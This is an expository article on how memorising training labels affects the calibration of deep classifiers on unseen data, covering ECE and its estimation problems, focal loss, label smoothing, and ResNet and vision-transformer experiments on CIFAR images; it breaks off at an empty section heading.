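# How memorising training data affects the calibration of deep classifiers on unseen data

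## Confidence, calibration and memorisation, and how the gap is measured

A classifier is a computer model that sorts inputs, such as photographs or sentences, into a fixed set of classes. A deep classifier uses a neural network with many layers, and it gives a probability for each class as well as picking one. Calibration is how closely those probabilities match how often the predictions are right. When a calibrated classifier makes predictions with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are correct. Calibration matters wherever people act on predictions. A hospital can send a low-confidence diagnosis to a doctor for a second look, but it has no easy way to catch a wrong diagnosis made with 99% confidence.

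Large deep classifiers can fit every label in their training set, including labels that are wrong. When they do, their confidence on those examples is close to 1. On unseen examples, their confidence is often well above their accuracy. It is hard to tell how much of this gap comes from memorisation.

Opinion on whether neural networks are calibrated has changed more than once. As Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues recount in *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022), Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana found in 2005 that the networks of the time were reasonably calibrated. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues then found in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) that much deeper networks were not, and in 2021 Minderer and colleagues argued that the newest designs were. The networks changed over those years, and calibration is also much harder to measure than accuracy.

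### From logits to probabilities

For each input, the last layer of the network computes one score per class. These scores are the logits, written $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The results are all positive and add up to 1. The model predicts the class with the largest logit, and its confidence is the probability of that class. The true-class probability is the probability of the correct class. It equals the confidence when the prediction is right and is smaller when the prediction is wrong.

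Multiplying all of a network's logits by the same positive number changes its confidence but none of its predicted classes. For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits gives 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and multiplying them by five raises the first probability to 0.993.

The usual training loss is cross-entropy, minus the natural logarithm of the true-class probability, averaged over the training set. For an example whose correct class is $y$, it is

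$$\ell = -\log p_y = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} e^{-(z_y - z_k)}\Big)$$

The true margin is the correct class's logit minus the largest of the others. Once it is positive, the prediction is right, and increasing it further cannot reduce the error rate. The loss, however, is at least $\log(1 + e^{-m})$ for a true margin of $m$, which is positive for every finite $m$. The slope of the loss with respect to the correct logit is $p_y - 1$, where $p_y$ is the true-class probability. Gradient descent, which changes the network in small steps that lower the loss, therefore keeps raising that logit as long as $p_y$ is below 1. The slope shrinks in size from 0.33 at a probability of 0.67 to 0.007 at 0.993, but it does not reach zero at any finite margin.

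Guo and colleagues suggested that networks likely become overconfident because, once they classify nearly all their training examples correctly, they can reduce the loss further only by becoming more confident. In *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) added that a network can raise its confidence by growing its weights, since larger weights produce larger logits. They also noted that cross-entropy reaches its minimum only as the weights go to infinity.

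The same growth increases the loss on an example that the network misclassifies. If the logits are again 2, 1 and 0 but the second class is correct, the loss is 1.41. Doubling the logits raises it to 2.14, and multiplying them by five raises it to 5.01, while confidence in the wrong class climbs to 0.993. If the training set still contained such examples, their losses would limit the growth of the logits. Once the network classifies every training example correctly, the training loss no longer includes a penalty for misplaced confidence.

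### Overfitting, memorisation and interpolation

A model overfits when further training improves its results on the training set but worsens them on new data. These results may be the loss or the error rate, and a model can overfit in one but not the other.

A model has memorised a training example if it predicts that example's label but would have predicted something else had the example been left out of training. Examples in the training set are called members, and all others are called non-members or held-out examples. A model interpolates the training set if it fits every label in it, including noisy ones.

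None of these implies the others in general. If the classes are easy to tell apart and the labels are clean, a model may fit every training example but have memorised hardly any, because it would have predicted most of them correctly without training on them. A network halfway through training may have memorised some mislabelled examples but not yet fitted the rest. When some labels are randomly wrong, though, interpolation requires memorisation, because the input contains no information about which labels are wrong.

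*What Interpolators Store and What They Express* (Nikolaou, 2026) makes that last point exact. Every interpolating model stores the same amount of label noise, equal to the number of training examples times the uncertainty about the label that remains once the input is known. The paper's test task has 4,096 training examples, with 20% of the labels flipped at random for half of the possible inputs and 10% for the other half, so every interpolating model stores 0.595 bits per example, or roughly 2,400 bits in all.

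The best possible error on new inputs for this task is 15%. A full-depth decision tree exceeded it by 13.1 percentage points, gradient boosting (which adds up many small trees) by 6.4, and a random forest (which averages trees) by 0.5. A method that Nikolaou built for the purpose exceeded it by only 0.1. It stores the training set in a look-up table, returns the stored label for any input in the table, and takes a majority vote over similar examples for everything else. Researchers call overfitting benign when the excess error vanishes as the training set grows, tempered when it settles at a fixed level, and catastrophic when the model fails altogether. The results above show that the amount memorised does not determine the error on new inputs. They concern only predicted classes, though, and a model's confidence could be wrong even where its predicted class is right.

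High confidence on a training example is weak evidence of memorisation, because the example may simply be easy. *Probing Memorization of Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) examines models pre-trained on tables of data and then fine-tuned, meaning trained further, on particular tables. A test based on the raw loss flagged 241 of 530 configurations, but in 230 of those the records were easy and the model could already predict them before fine-tuning. Comparison with the model before fine-tuning left 11 cases of detectable memorisation. Establishing memorisation therefore requires comparing a model trained with the example to one trained without it.

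### Calibration, reliability diagrams and ECE

Perfect calibration is the condition that, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1, the predictions made with confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$:

$$\mathbb{P}(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the correct class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. A calibrated model can still be uninformative. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) gives the example of a model that answers 0.5 for every picture in a set of half dogs and half cats, which makes it calibrated but useless. Measures such as cross-entropy reflect both calibration and informativeness. They can be split into a calibration part and a remainder, called refinement error, that no adjustment of the probabilities can remove.

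A reliability diagram shows how well a model is calibrated. It groups predictions into bins by confidence, for instance 0.8 to 0.9, and plots each bin's accuracy against its confidence. A calibrated model's bars end on the diagonal. Bars that end below it indicate overconfidence, because accuracy is lower than confidence, and bars that end above it indicate underconfidence. Wang's survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) reverses the two. The diagram does not show how many predictions fall in each bin, so a bar that ends far from the diagonal may represent only a few predictions.

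The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. With $n$ predictions in $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$,

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(B_m) - \mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in a bin, $\mathrm{acc}$ their accuracy and $\mathrm{conf}$ their mean confidence. An ECE of 0.05 means that confidence and accuracy differ by five percentage points on average. The absolute value discards the direction of the error, so the number alone does not reveal whether a model is overconfident or underconfident.

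### What goes wrong with ECE

Averaging within a bin lets opposite errors cancel. Suppose half the predictions between 0.8 and 0.9 have confidence 0.81 and accuracy 0.91, and the other half have confidence 0.89 and accuracy 0.79. Every prediction is off by 0.10, but the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with unlimited data, binning can only lower the measured error, and that for any choice of bins there are data on which the measured error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49. They also tested an image classifier whose probabilities they had already corrected on 25,000 pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With fifteen bins, the measured calibration error was about 0.02, but finer bins showed that the true error was at least twice that.

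Small samples distort the result the other way. If a bin holds 20 predictions from a perfectly calibrated model, each with confidence 0.9, the share of correct ones will differ from 0.9 by about 0.05 on average, by chance alone. Because ECE uses absolute values, these differences add up across bins instead of cancelling. With 2,000 predictions in the bin, the average difference is about 0.005.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured this bias for realistic models. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers and drew artificial test sets from the curves, so they knew the true calibration error. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models. In a further simulation, reliably detecting a miscalibration of 2% required more than 10,000 examples, and with fewer than 500 examples only a miscalibration above 10%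 was detectable. Roelofs and colleagues suspect that the bias may have affected earlier conclusions, including those of Guo and colleagues. Their remedy, ECE-sweep, puts the same number of predictions in each bin and uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

The two distortions act in opposite directions, so a binned ECE is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true calibration error, as Futami and Fujisawa point out in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024). Using more bins reduces the cancellation but leaves fewer examples in each bin. For two-class problems in which accuracy varies smoothly with confidence, Futami and Fujisawa show that the best number of bins grows with the cube root of the number of test examples. The bound on the estimation error shrinks at the same rate, so halving it takes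 eight times as much data. In practice people often choose the number of bins by habit (15 bins of equal width is common) or by trial, and Valdenegro-Toro's lecture notes *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) still treat it as a value to tune by hand.

*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) offers an alternative to bins, but restates a proof that no method can estimate the squared version of ECE accurately for all possible data, however large the sample. Estimation fails when the mismatch between confidence and accuracy varies sharply between nearly equal confidences, which ordinary classifiers seldom produce. The paper's method sorts the predictions by confidence, multiplies each one's error by that of its neighbour and averages the products. Because the chance errors of neighbours are independent, they cancel on average and leave the bias that neighbours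 share.

In *V-ECE*, Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026) fit a correction to the model's probabilities on part of the held-out data, then measure how much it improves a suitable score on the rest. An imperfect correction improves the score less, on average, than a perfect one would, so the average estimate of calibration error can be too low but not too high. Unlike plain ECE, the method also distinguishes overconfidence from underconfidence.

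A further limitation has nothing to do with sampling. ECE looks only at the predicted class, and a doctor may care a good deal about whether the 10% for a rare cancer is right. Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, therefore proposed a classwise version, which they call static calibration error. It bins the probabilities for each class separately and averages over the $K$ classes:

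$$\mathrm{SCE} = \frac{\mathrm{ECE}_1 + \mathrm{ECE}_2 + \dots + \mathrm{ECE}_K}{K}$$

Here $\mathrm{ECE}_k$ is the earlier formula applied to the probabilities that the model gives to class $k$ on all the examples, whether or not it predicts that class. In each bin, $\mathrm{acc}$ is then the share of examples that belong to class $k$, and $\mathrm{conf}$ is their mean probability for it. The choice between ECE and a classwise measure can change how well calibrated a model appears. On ImageNet, Nixon and colleagues applied a standard correction that replaces each probability with the accuracy of its bin. ECE fell from 0.067 to 0.015, but a class-by-class version of ECE fell only from 0.224 to 0.181. Classwise measures are less informative when there are many classes, because most of the probabilities are then close to zero and dominate the average.

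A trained network gives most of its predictions a confidence near 1, so with bins of equal width, one or two bins determine the whole result. Adaptive ECE instead sets the bin boundaries so that every bin holds the same number of predictions. Roelofs and colleagues found that bins with equal counts reduced the bias of every binned estimator they tried. Measures with similar names can differ. Nixon and colleagues' adaptive measure is also classwise, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues use the name adaptive ECE for a measure of the predicted class only. According to *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"* (2022), a widely used program for static calibration error does not follow that measure's definition.

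Plain ECE was still the main measure in use when *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) reviewed its drawbacks. Some newer work prefers a corrected estimator. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses ECE-sweep throughout. A difference between 0.02 and 0.03 on a test set of 1,000 examples deserves little weight, but a difference between 0.01 and 0.12 is much harder to attribute to estimation error.

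### Why training data cannot replace held-out data

Computing ECE on members gives a train ECE, and computing it on non-members gives a test ECE. The two can be far apart. Suppose a model has a mean confidence of 0.99 on its training data and all its predictions there are correct, while its 1,000 test predictions fall into two groups.

| Data | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
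|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | all | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Test, high confidence | 800 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.13 |
| Test, low confidence | 200 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The train ECE is 0.01, and the test ECE is 0.8 × 0.13 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.124. Test accuracy is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.78, so the test error is 0.22. Mean test confidence is 0.8 × 0.98 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.904. From training to held-out data, the model's confidence falls by about 0.09 while its accuracy falls by 0.22, so it is overconfident on held-out data even though it is less confident there than on its training data.

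The calibration generalisation gap is the absolute difference between test ECE and train ECE, here 0.114. The error generalisation gap is the absolute difference between test and train error rates, here 0.22. In Carrell and colleagues' experiments, the calibration gap did not exceed the error gap, but this is not a theorem.

The low train ECE in the example carries almost no information about calibration. Once a model interpolates, its accuracy is 1 in every bin of training data, so its train ECE is just 1 minus its mean confidence, and any increase in confidence lowers it, justified or not. On held-out data, the same increase also raises confidence in wrong predictions. If confidence went to 1 everywhere, the test ECE would equal the test error, 0.22 in the example. Real networks behave much like this. Carrell and colleagues observed a network whose train ECE approached zero while its test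 ECE approached its test error, and *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026) reports a train ECE near zero and a persistently high test ECE for networks trained with Muon, a recent optimiser.

ECE uses labels to estimate how often predictions at a given confidence are correct, which works only if the labels did not influence the predictions. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) therefore defines the binned estimate on a sample independent of the model's training. Training labels do not meet this requirement because the model is fitted to them.

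How badly calibration estimates from training data fail depends on the model. Futami and Fujisawa express this with a setup in which examples are drawn in pairs and a coin toss decides which of each pair goes into the training set and which into the test set. The extra bias from using training data is small if the difference between the calibration errors on the two sets reveals little about how the coins fell. They suggest that for a model that generalises well, the training set might even give the better estimate, since it is usually much larger than the test set. This is reasonable for a model that has memorised very little, but held-out data is needed to establish that it has.

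### Three meanings of "diffuse"

Saying that a model's predictions are more diffuse on held-out data than on training data can mean at least three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

It may mean only that confidence is lower on non-members than on members. The worked example fits this meaning, since confidence is 0.904 on non-members and 0.99 on members. Is a real network's confidence lower on held-out examples, and does it drop by as much as accuracy does?

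Diffuse can also describe a single prediction whose probability is spread over many classes. *Robust Calibration with Multi-domain Temperature Scaling* (2022) uses the word this way, noting that dividing the logits by a larger temperature gives more diffuse probabilities. Entropy, $-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$, measures this spread and is zero when one class has all the probability. Predictions with the same confidence can differ in entropy. If a model gives 0.60 to one class and 0.40 to another, the entropy is 0.97 bits, but if it divides the 0.40 evenly among nine other classes, the entropy is 2.24 bits. Measuring entropy on held-out predictions, especially the wrong ones, shows whether the model spreads its probability or still gives nearly all of it to one class.

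Finally, models trained separately, on different samples or from different random starting points, may give different answers to the same input. Nikolaou measures this by the entropy of the predicted class over fresh draws of the training set. On the task with flipped labels, the entropy was 0.007 bits for the look-up-table method and 0.660 bits for the decision tree. Models can disagree in this way without any diffuse prediction in the second sense. If ten networks each have a confidence of 0.99 in their answer, and five answer "cat" and five "dog", their average prediction is an even split, but someone with only one of the networks sees 0.99. The questions are whether separately trained models disagree about held-out inputs and whether the confidence of any one of them reflects that disagreement.

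## Residual networks on CIFAR images: the loss overfits while accuracy does not

The best-known evidence that fitting a training set damages calibration comes from experiments on two image datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Each holds 60,000 colour photographs, 32 pixels on a side, in 10 and 100 classes respectively. The studies below typically train on 45,000 images, keep 5,000 for tuning and test on 10,000. Most of the classifiers are residual networks, or ResNets, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input. This design makes very deep networks trainable, and such networks can fit every CIFAR training label.

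### The loss rises while the error falls

Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 for 500 epochs, or passes through the training set, with stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, by ten at epochs 250 and 375. Test error and test cross-entropy both dropped at epoch 250. The cross-entropy then overfitted for the rest of training, but the test error fell from 29% to 27%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the overfitting.

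The ECE of their finished networks, on test images, was as follows.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet, 5 layers | 0.030 | 0.049 |
| DenseNet, 40 layers | 0.033 | 0.104 |
| Wide ResNet, 32 layers | 0.045 | 0.150 |
| ResNet, 110 layers | 0.046 | 0.165 |

LeNet, a much older and less accurate design, had an average confidence on CIFAR-100 that was close to its accuracy. The contrast is weaker on CIFAR-10, partly because if a network is wrong on 5% of images, its average confidence can exceed its accuracy by at most five percentage points.

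To find out what had changed since LeNet, Guo and colleagues varied one design choice at a time. Adding layers to a ResNet, or filters to each layer, substantially raised its ECE. Batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard mean and spread, made a six-layer network slightly more accurate but worse calibrated. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero at every step, improved calibration. In a 110-layer ResNet, the ECE kept falling as they increased weight decay well past the setting that gave the best accuracy.

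Guo and colleagues wrote that they could not claim causality. That is perhaps too cautious about the design choices, since they changed these deliberately and the ECE changed as a result. But the experiments do not show how the design choices affect calibration. A deeper network fits its training set faster, makes fewer mistakes and produces different logits, and any of these could affect its calibration.

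*A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) splits the loss into calibration error and refinement error and tracks both while a network trains on CIFAR images. Validation accuracy stayed constant and refinement error stayed fairly flat, so the rise in validation loss came only from calibration error. The network still told the classes apart as well as before, but its probabilities had become wrong.

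### Which images the extra loss comes from

Mukhoti and colleagues looked at the same pattern image by image. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 350 epochs, dividing the learning rate by 10 after epochs 150 and 250. At each epoch they recorded the loss and entropy separately for correct and incorrect predictions.

The training loss broadly fell throughout. The network classified every training image correctly by epoch 300, but its confidence kept rising over the last 50 epochs, when images with somewhat lower confidence moved into the top confidence bin, above 0.96.

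The average test loss rose markedly after epoch 150. The loss on correctly classified test images continued to fall, so the whole increase came from the misclassified ones. The ECE also rose, from 0.017 at epoch 151 to 0.044 at epoch 350, while the test error fell from 7.3% to 4.95%.

Average losses over misclassified images are hard to compare between epochs because the set of misclassified images changes. Between epochs 151 and 350 the number of mistakes fell by about a third, and those that remained were probably the hardest. If so, the average loss per mistake would have risen somewhat even if no prediction had got worse. This cannot fully explain the rise, because the average loss over all test images, which covers the same images at both epochs, rose too.

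Entropy fell during training for both correct and incorrect test predictions. Lower entropy alone does not show which class gained probability, but the loss on the misclassified images rose, which means that the probability of their true class fell. On these images, the network was therefore concentrating probability on the wrong class.

By the end of training, 96% of the test images had a confidence of at least 0.99, and 96.7% of those predictions were right. The other 3.3% were wrong, and they made up about 3.1% of all test images and nearly two thirds of the network's mistakes. So the network usually put nearly all its probability on a single class for held-out images, even when it was wrong.

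### Growing weights as the mechanism

Mukhoti and colleagues attribute this sharpening to the growth of the weights, which lowers the cross-entropy loss on the training set. The last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features that the earlier layers extract, so doubling its weights doubles every logit. For linear models, the weights provably grow without limit once every training example is classified correctly.

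This kind of growth affects right and wrong predictions alike. If the network computes logits of 3, 1 and 0 for an image with three possible classes, doubling them gives 6, 2 and 0 whether or not the predicted class is correct.

| | Logits 3, 1, 0 | Logits 6, 2, 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.00 |
| Entropy (bits) | 0.76 | 0.15 |
| Loss if the first class is correct | 0.17 | 0.02 |
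| Loss if the second class is correct | 2.17 | 4.02 |

Doubling the logits changes the probabilities and the entropy in the same way whether the prediction is right or wrong, but it lowers the loss by 0.15 on a right prediction and raises it by 1.85 on a wrong one. If every image had logits like these, doubling would lower the average loss only at an accuracy above 92.5%. A second doubling, to 12, 4 and 0, would lower the loss by 0.02 on each right prediction and raise it by 3.98 on each wrong one, so it would lower the average loss only at an accuracy above 99.5%.

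At a test accuracy of 95%, the first doubling lowers the test loss and the second raises it. At a training accuracy of 100%, both doublings lower the training loss. This toy calculation reproduces the pattern in the CIFAR curves, where the test loss falls and then rises while the training loss keeps falling.

Neither study trained networks with and without particular images, so neither measured memorisation, but test accuracy gives a rough estimate of it. A network that classifies 95% of unseen images correctly would presumably have classified about 95% of its training images correctly without having seen them, which leaves about 5% that it memorised. For the same ResNet on CIFAR-100, whose test error was 23%, the memorised share would be about 23%. By this estimate, most of the near-certain training predictions are on images that the network did not need to memorise. But memorising the rest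 seems to have removed the losses that had limited the logits, which allowed confidence to rise on all other images, including the test images that the network gets wrong.

This argument is arithmetic, and the timing in the CIFAR experiments supports it only loosely. The ECE began to rise at epoch 150, well before the network had fitted every training image. The learning rate also dropped at epoch 150, which changed the error, the loss and the weights together. Guo and colleagues likewise saw the loss overfit after a learning-rate drop. Because several curves bend at the same epoch, the timing does not show which change caused the others.

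### Focal loss as a test

A stronger test is to weaken the incentive for high confidence and see whether calibration improves. Focal loss does this by multiplying the cross-entropy by a factor that shrinks as the true-class probability $p_y$ rises:

$$\ell_{\text{focal}} = -(1-p_y)^{\gamma} \log p_y$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is ordinary cross-entropy. For larger $\gamma$, examples that the network already classifies confidently count for much less. Mukhoti and colleagues show that the gradient on the last layer's weights equals the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by

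$$g(p_y,\gamma) = (1-p_y)^{\gamma} - \gamma\, p_y (1-p_y)^{\gamma-1} \log p_y$$

For $\gamma = 3$, this multiplier is 1.29 at a true-class probability of 0.1, 0.38 at 0.5 and 0.004 at 0.9. Focal loss therefore raises low probabilities faster than cross-entropy does, but barely raises probabilities that are already high.

The second way to read focal loss is through entropy. For $\gamma \geq 1$ and a label that is certain,

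$$\ell_{\text{focal}} \;\geq\; -\log p_y - \gamma H(p)$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy of the prediction, here with natural logarithms. The right-hand side is cross-entropy with a reward for spreading the probability, and reducing focal loss pushes down this quantity's upper bound. A bound is a loose guide to what training actually does. Focal loss still reaches zero only when the true-class probability is 1, so it slows the growth of confidence on a training set that the network can fit, without removing the incentive.

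Mukhoti and colleagues trained the same ResNet-50 with cross-entropy and with three values of $\gamma$. The test loss reported below is always cross-entropy, whichever loss they used for training.

| Training loss | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-10 ECE | CIFAR-10 test loss | CIFAR-100 error | CIFAR-100 ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 4.95% | 0.044 | 0.41 | 23.3% | 0.175 |
| Focal, $\gamma = 1$ | 4.93% | 0.034 | 0.23 | 22.8% | 0.129 |
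| Focal, $\gamma = 2$ | 4.98% | 0.024 | 0.19 | 23.2% | 0.086 |
| Focal, $\gamma = 3$ | 5.25% | 0.015 | 0.18 | 22.8% | 0.051 |

The ECE fell with each increase in $\gamma$, while the error hardly changed. With focal loss, the loss on misclassified test images also rose much less after epoch 150, though the entropy of those predictions was only marginally higher. When $\gamma$ was adjusted for each example, 46% of test images had a confidence of 0.99 or more, and 99.6% of those predictions were right. With cross-entropy, 96% of test images had that level of confidence.

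The last layer's weights behaved roughly as the mechanism requires. Early in training, they were larger under focal loss than under cross-entropy. Between epochs 150 and 250 the order reversed, and the cross-entropy network ended with the largest weights. But logits depend on features as well as weights, and the cross-entropy network had the largest features throughout training, even while it was still well calibrated. The weights of earlier layers are harder to interpret because batch normalisation and weight decay affect what their size means.

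These experiments show that replacing cross-entropy with focal loss causes overconfidence to fall in these networks. They are weaker evidence that it does so by restraining the weights, because focal loss also lowers confidence in another way. If the first of two classes has a 90% chance of being correct, cross-entropy is lowest at a prediction of 0.90, but focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ is lowest at about 0.77. Focal loss therefore pushes predictions towards underconfidence, which can partly cancel a network's overconfidence. When the network is less overconfident to begin with, focal loss can overcorrect. On a collection of film reviews, focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ raised the ECE of a language classifier from 0.074 to 0.161, and the best correction afterwards was to sharpen its predictions.

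Lin, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Weighted Gradients for Model Calibration*, instead attribute the benefit mainly to the weighting factor, which roughly estimates how uncertain each example is. Zhou, Gruber and colleagues (2025) point out in *Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* that inverse focal loss has also improved calibration in some settings, although it multiplies cross-entropy by $(1+p_y)^{\gamma}$ and so gives confident examples more weight. If opposite weightings can both help, an improvement under one of them does not by itself show why networks become overconfident.

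### Blocking the growth directly

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues, 2025) examined the direction of training steps in small networks trained without weight decay on tasks such as addition modulo 113. Once a network had reached 100% training accuracy, its steps lined up strongly with a direction that scales up the logits, mostly by scaling up the weights, without changing any prediction. This is good evidence that training tends to scale up the logits after a network has fitted its training data, although the networks were tiny and the study was about delayed learning, not calibration.

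Prieto and colleagues blocked this growth by removing the part of each training step that points along the current weights. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, applied the method layer by layer to an 18-layer ResNet trained on a tenth of CIFAR-10. Averaged over 20 runs with the method and 20 without, accuracy was about 75% in both cases. The method lowered the largest logit from 13.6 to 13.0 and mean confidence from 0.920 to 0.914, both more than chance would explain. The ECE fell from 0.168 to 0.161, which could be chance. In a wider, 28-layer network with five runs each way, the largest logit fell much further, from 12.1 to 8.7, and the ECE fell from 0.14 to 0.12.

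These results support a causal link between steps along the weights and large logits, but they leave most of the overconfidence unexplained. A network with a confidence of 0.914 and an accuracy of 75% is still badly calibrated. The smaller logits also did not come from smaller weights, since the final size of the weights in the 18-layer network was practically identical with the intervention (79.72) and without it (79.69). Logits can also grow when a layer's weights turn to align better with its inputs without changing size, and the intervention does not prevent this. Weight growth is therefore at best one of several ways a network can become more confident.

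### Label smoothing and mixup

Other remedies, such as label smoothing, make the training labels slightly uncertain. With ten classes and a smoothing of 0.05, the correct class gets a target of 0.95 and each of the others about 0.006. The loss is then lowest when the correct logit exceeds the others by about 5.1, and a larger gap increases the loss. Unlike focal loss, label smoothing entirely removes the incentive for logits to grow without limit.

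In the experiments of Mukhoti and colleagues, label smoothing reduced the ResNet-50's ECE from 0.044 to 0.030 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.175 to 0.078 on CIFAR-100. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, it turned overconfidence into underconfidence of about the same size, so the ECE was 0.152, against 0.153 for the cross-entropy network. The best temperature fell from 1.4, which lowers a network's confidence, to 0.7, which raises it.

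Mixup trains a network on blends of two images, with their labels blended in the same proportion. In *Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025), predicted confidence peaked at about 0.99 with mixup, against 1.00 with ordinary labels. *Balancing Two Classifiers via A Simplex ETF Structure for Model Calibration* (2025) reports that confidence drops rapidly as the mixing parameter grows and the blending gets stronger, until the network becomes underconfident. These results show that training targets affect confidence on unseen images, but they do not isolate the effect of memorisation, because mixup changes the labels on all the training examples, whether or not the network would have memorised them.

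### Repeats in 2025 and 2026

*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (2026) reports the same basic pattern. With ordinary training on CIFAR-10, validation loss and ECE reach their best values early and then get worse, while confidence levels off near its maximum within tens of epochs. With reinforcement learning, the paper's alternative, confidence rises more slowly than accuracy. The network was so underconfident early on that its ECE exceeded 0.6, but the ECE later reached a lower minimum than with ordinary training, at a point where accuracy was already high. This suggests that the early rise to high confidence results from the training method and is not necessary for accuracy, although the two methods differ in more than how quickly confidence rises.

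*Too Sharp, Too Sure* reports near-zero train ECE for every training method it compared with a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The methods' ECE differed only on test data.

The effect of network size on calibration looks less general than it did in 2017. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), later work by Minderer and colleagues found that a network's design matters more for calibration than its size. In *FedLAS*, Bahavan, Seneviratne and Halgamuge (2026) report cross-entropy results for a ResNet-50 that resemble the older ones, with an ECE of 0.059 on CIFAR-10 and 0.136 on CIFAR-100. A newer design does not guarantee good calibration, though. They also fine-tuned a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, to distinguish 200 bird species. With cross-entropy, it had an accuracy of 66% and an ECE of 0.269. With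 label smoothing, it had an accuracy of 83% and an ECE of 0.054. Because accuracy also differed so much and each bird figure comes from a single run, part of the difference in ECE may come from one training run having gone badly.

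## A vision transformer on 10,000 images: calibrated on training data, overconfident on test data

The residual networks above had all trained on the same images hundreds of times. Carrell and colleagues varied this repetition by training the same architecture on either a small set of images repeated every epoch or a stream of images that were always new. They tracked the ECE on training and test data.

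They start from an inequality that mirrors the usual split of test error into training error and a generalisation gap:

$$\text{test ECE} \;\leq\; \text{train ECE} + |\text{test ECE} - \text{train ECE}|$$

This is true of any two numbers, so the argument depends on two empirical claims about the terms on the right, both for networks trained with cross-entropy. The first is that train ECE stays close to zero throughout training, even while the network still misclassifies many training images. The second is that the calibration generalisation gap is at most the error generalisation gap. If both hold, a network whose accuracy carries over to new data is also well calibrated there.

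### Reused images and fresh images

The images come from CIFAR-5m, a larger, synthetic version of CIFAR-10 with 5 million training images and 1 million test images. A generative model trained on CIFAR-10 produced the images, and a large classifier labelled them. Networks trained on CIFAR-5m do about as well on the real CIFAR-10 test set as networks trained on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-5m is large enough that a network can train for a long time without repeating an image.

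The main experiments trained a small vision transformer, with patches of 4 by 4 pixels, to distinguish cars from trucks. In one condition it trained for 100 epochs on the same 10,000 images. In the other it trained for equally long, but on new images each epoch, 1 million in all. The experiments used no pre-training and no random cropping or flipping, which would have made the repeated images partly new. Carrell and colleagues call the first condition overparameterised and the second underparameterised, but the network is the same in both, and the terms refer to whether it can fit its data.

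With reused images, train and test ECE were both below 0.05 for roughly the first thousand batches, although the test error was above 20%. Carrell and colleagues looked closely at three moments:

- At batch 608 the test error was still high, and confidence matched accuracy well.
- By batch 992 the test error had fallen further, but the test ECE had begun to rise. Most predictions had a confidence of 0.9 or more.
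- By batch 4,032 training error and train ECE were approaching zero. Most test predictions were in the top confidence bin, and the test ECE was close to the test error.

The training error was still falling after batch 992, so the overconfidence began before the network had fitted all its training images. The ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 also became overconfident before it had fitted all its training images, but its learning rate dropped at the same moment. The vision transformer trained at a constant learning rate, so a drop in the learning rate could not have caused its overconfidence.

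With fresh images, train and test ECE both ended near zero. The two conditions had similar test ECE until about batch 500 and then separated.

The fresh-image network may have been less overconfident only because it saw a hundred times as many different images and so made fewer mistakes. Carrell and colleagues therefore also compared networks at similar test errors. They trained eight networks to the end on fixed sets of 500 to 10,000 images, and the final test ECE rose roughly in line with the test error. When the fresh-image network reached similar test errors during training, its test ECE was about 0.05 or less over a wide range. This compares a partly trained network with fully trained ones, but Carrell and colleagues report similar results for fresh-image networks that had finished training.

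Reusing a small set of images made this network overconfident, and its lower accuracy does not explain why. Carrell and colleagues did not test which images the network had memorised, so attributing the overconfidence to memorisation is an inference, though a fairly direct one.

The second claim held at every stage of training for the other designs tested, including residual networks, DenseNet, AlexNet and MLP-Mixer, a design without convolutions. It also held for networks of several sizes with all ten classes and 25,000 images.

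### How much of the second claim is arithmetic

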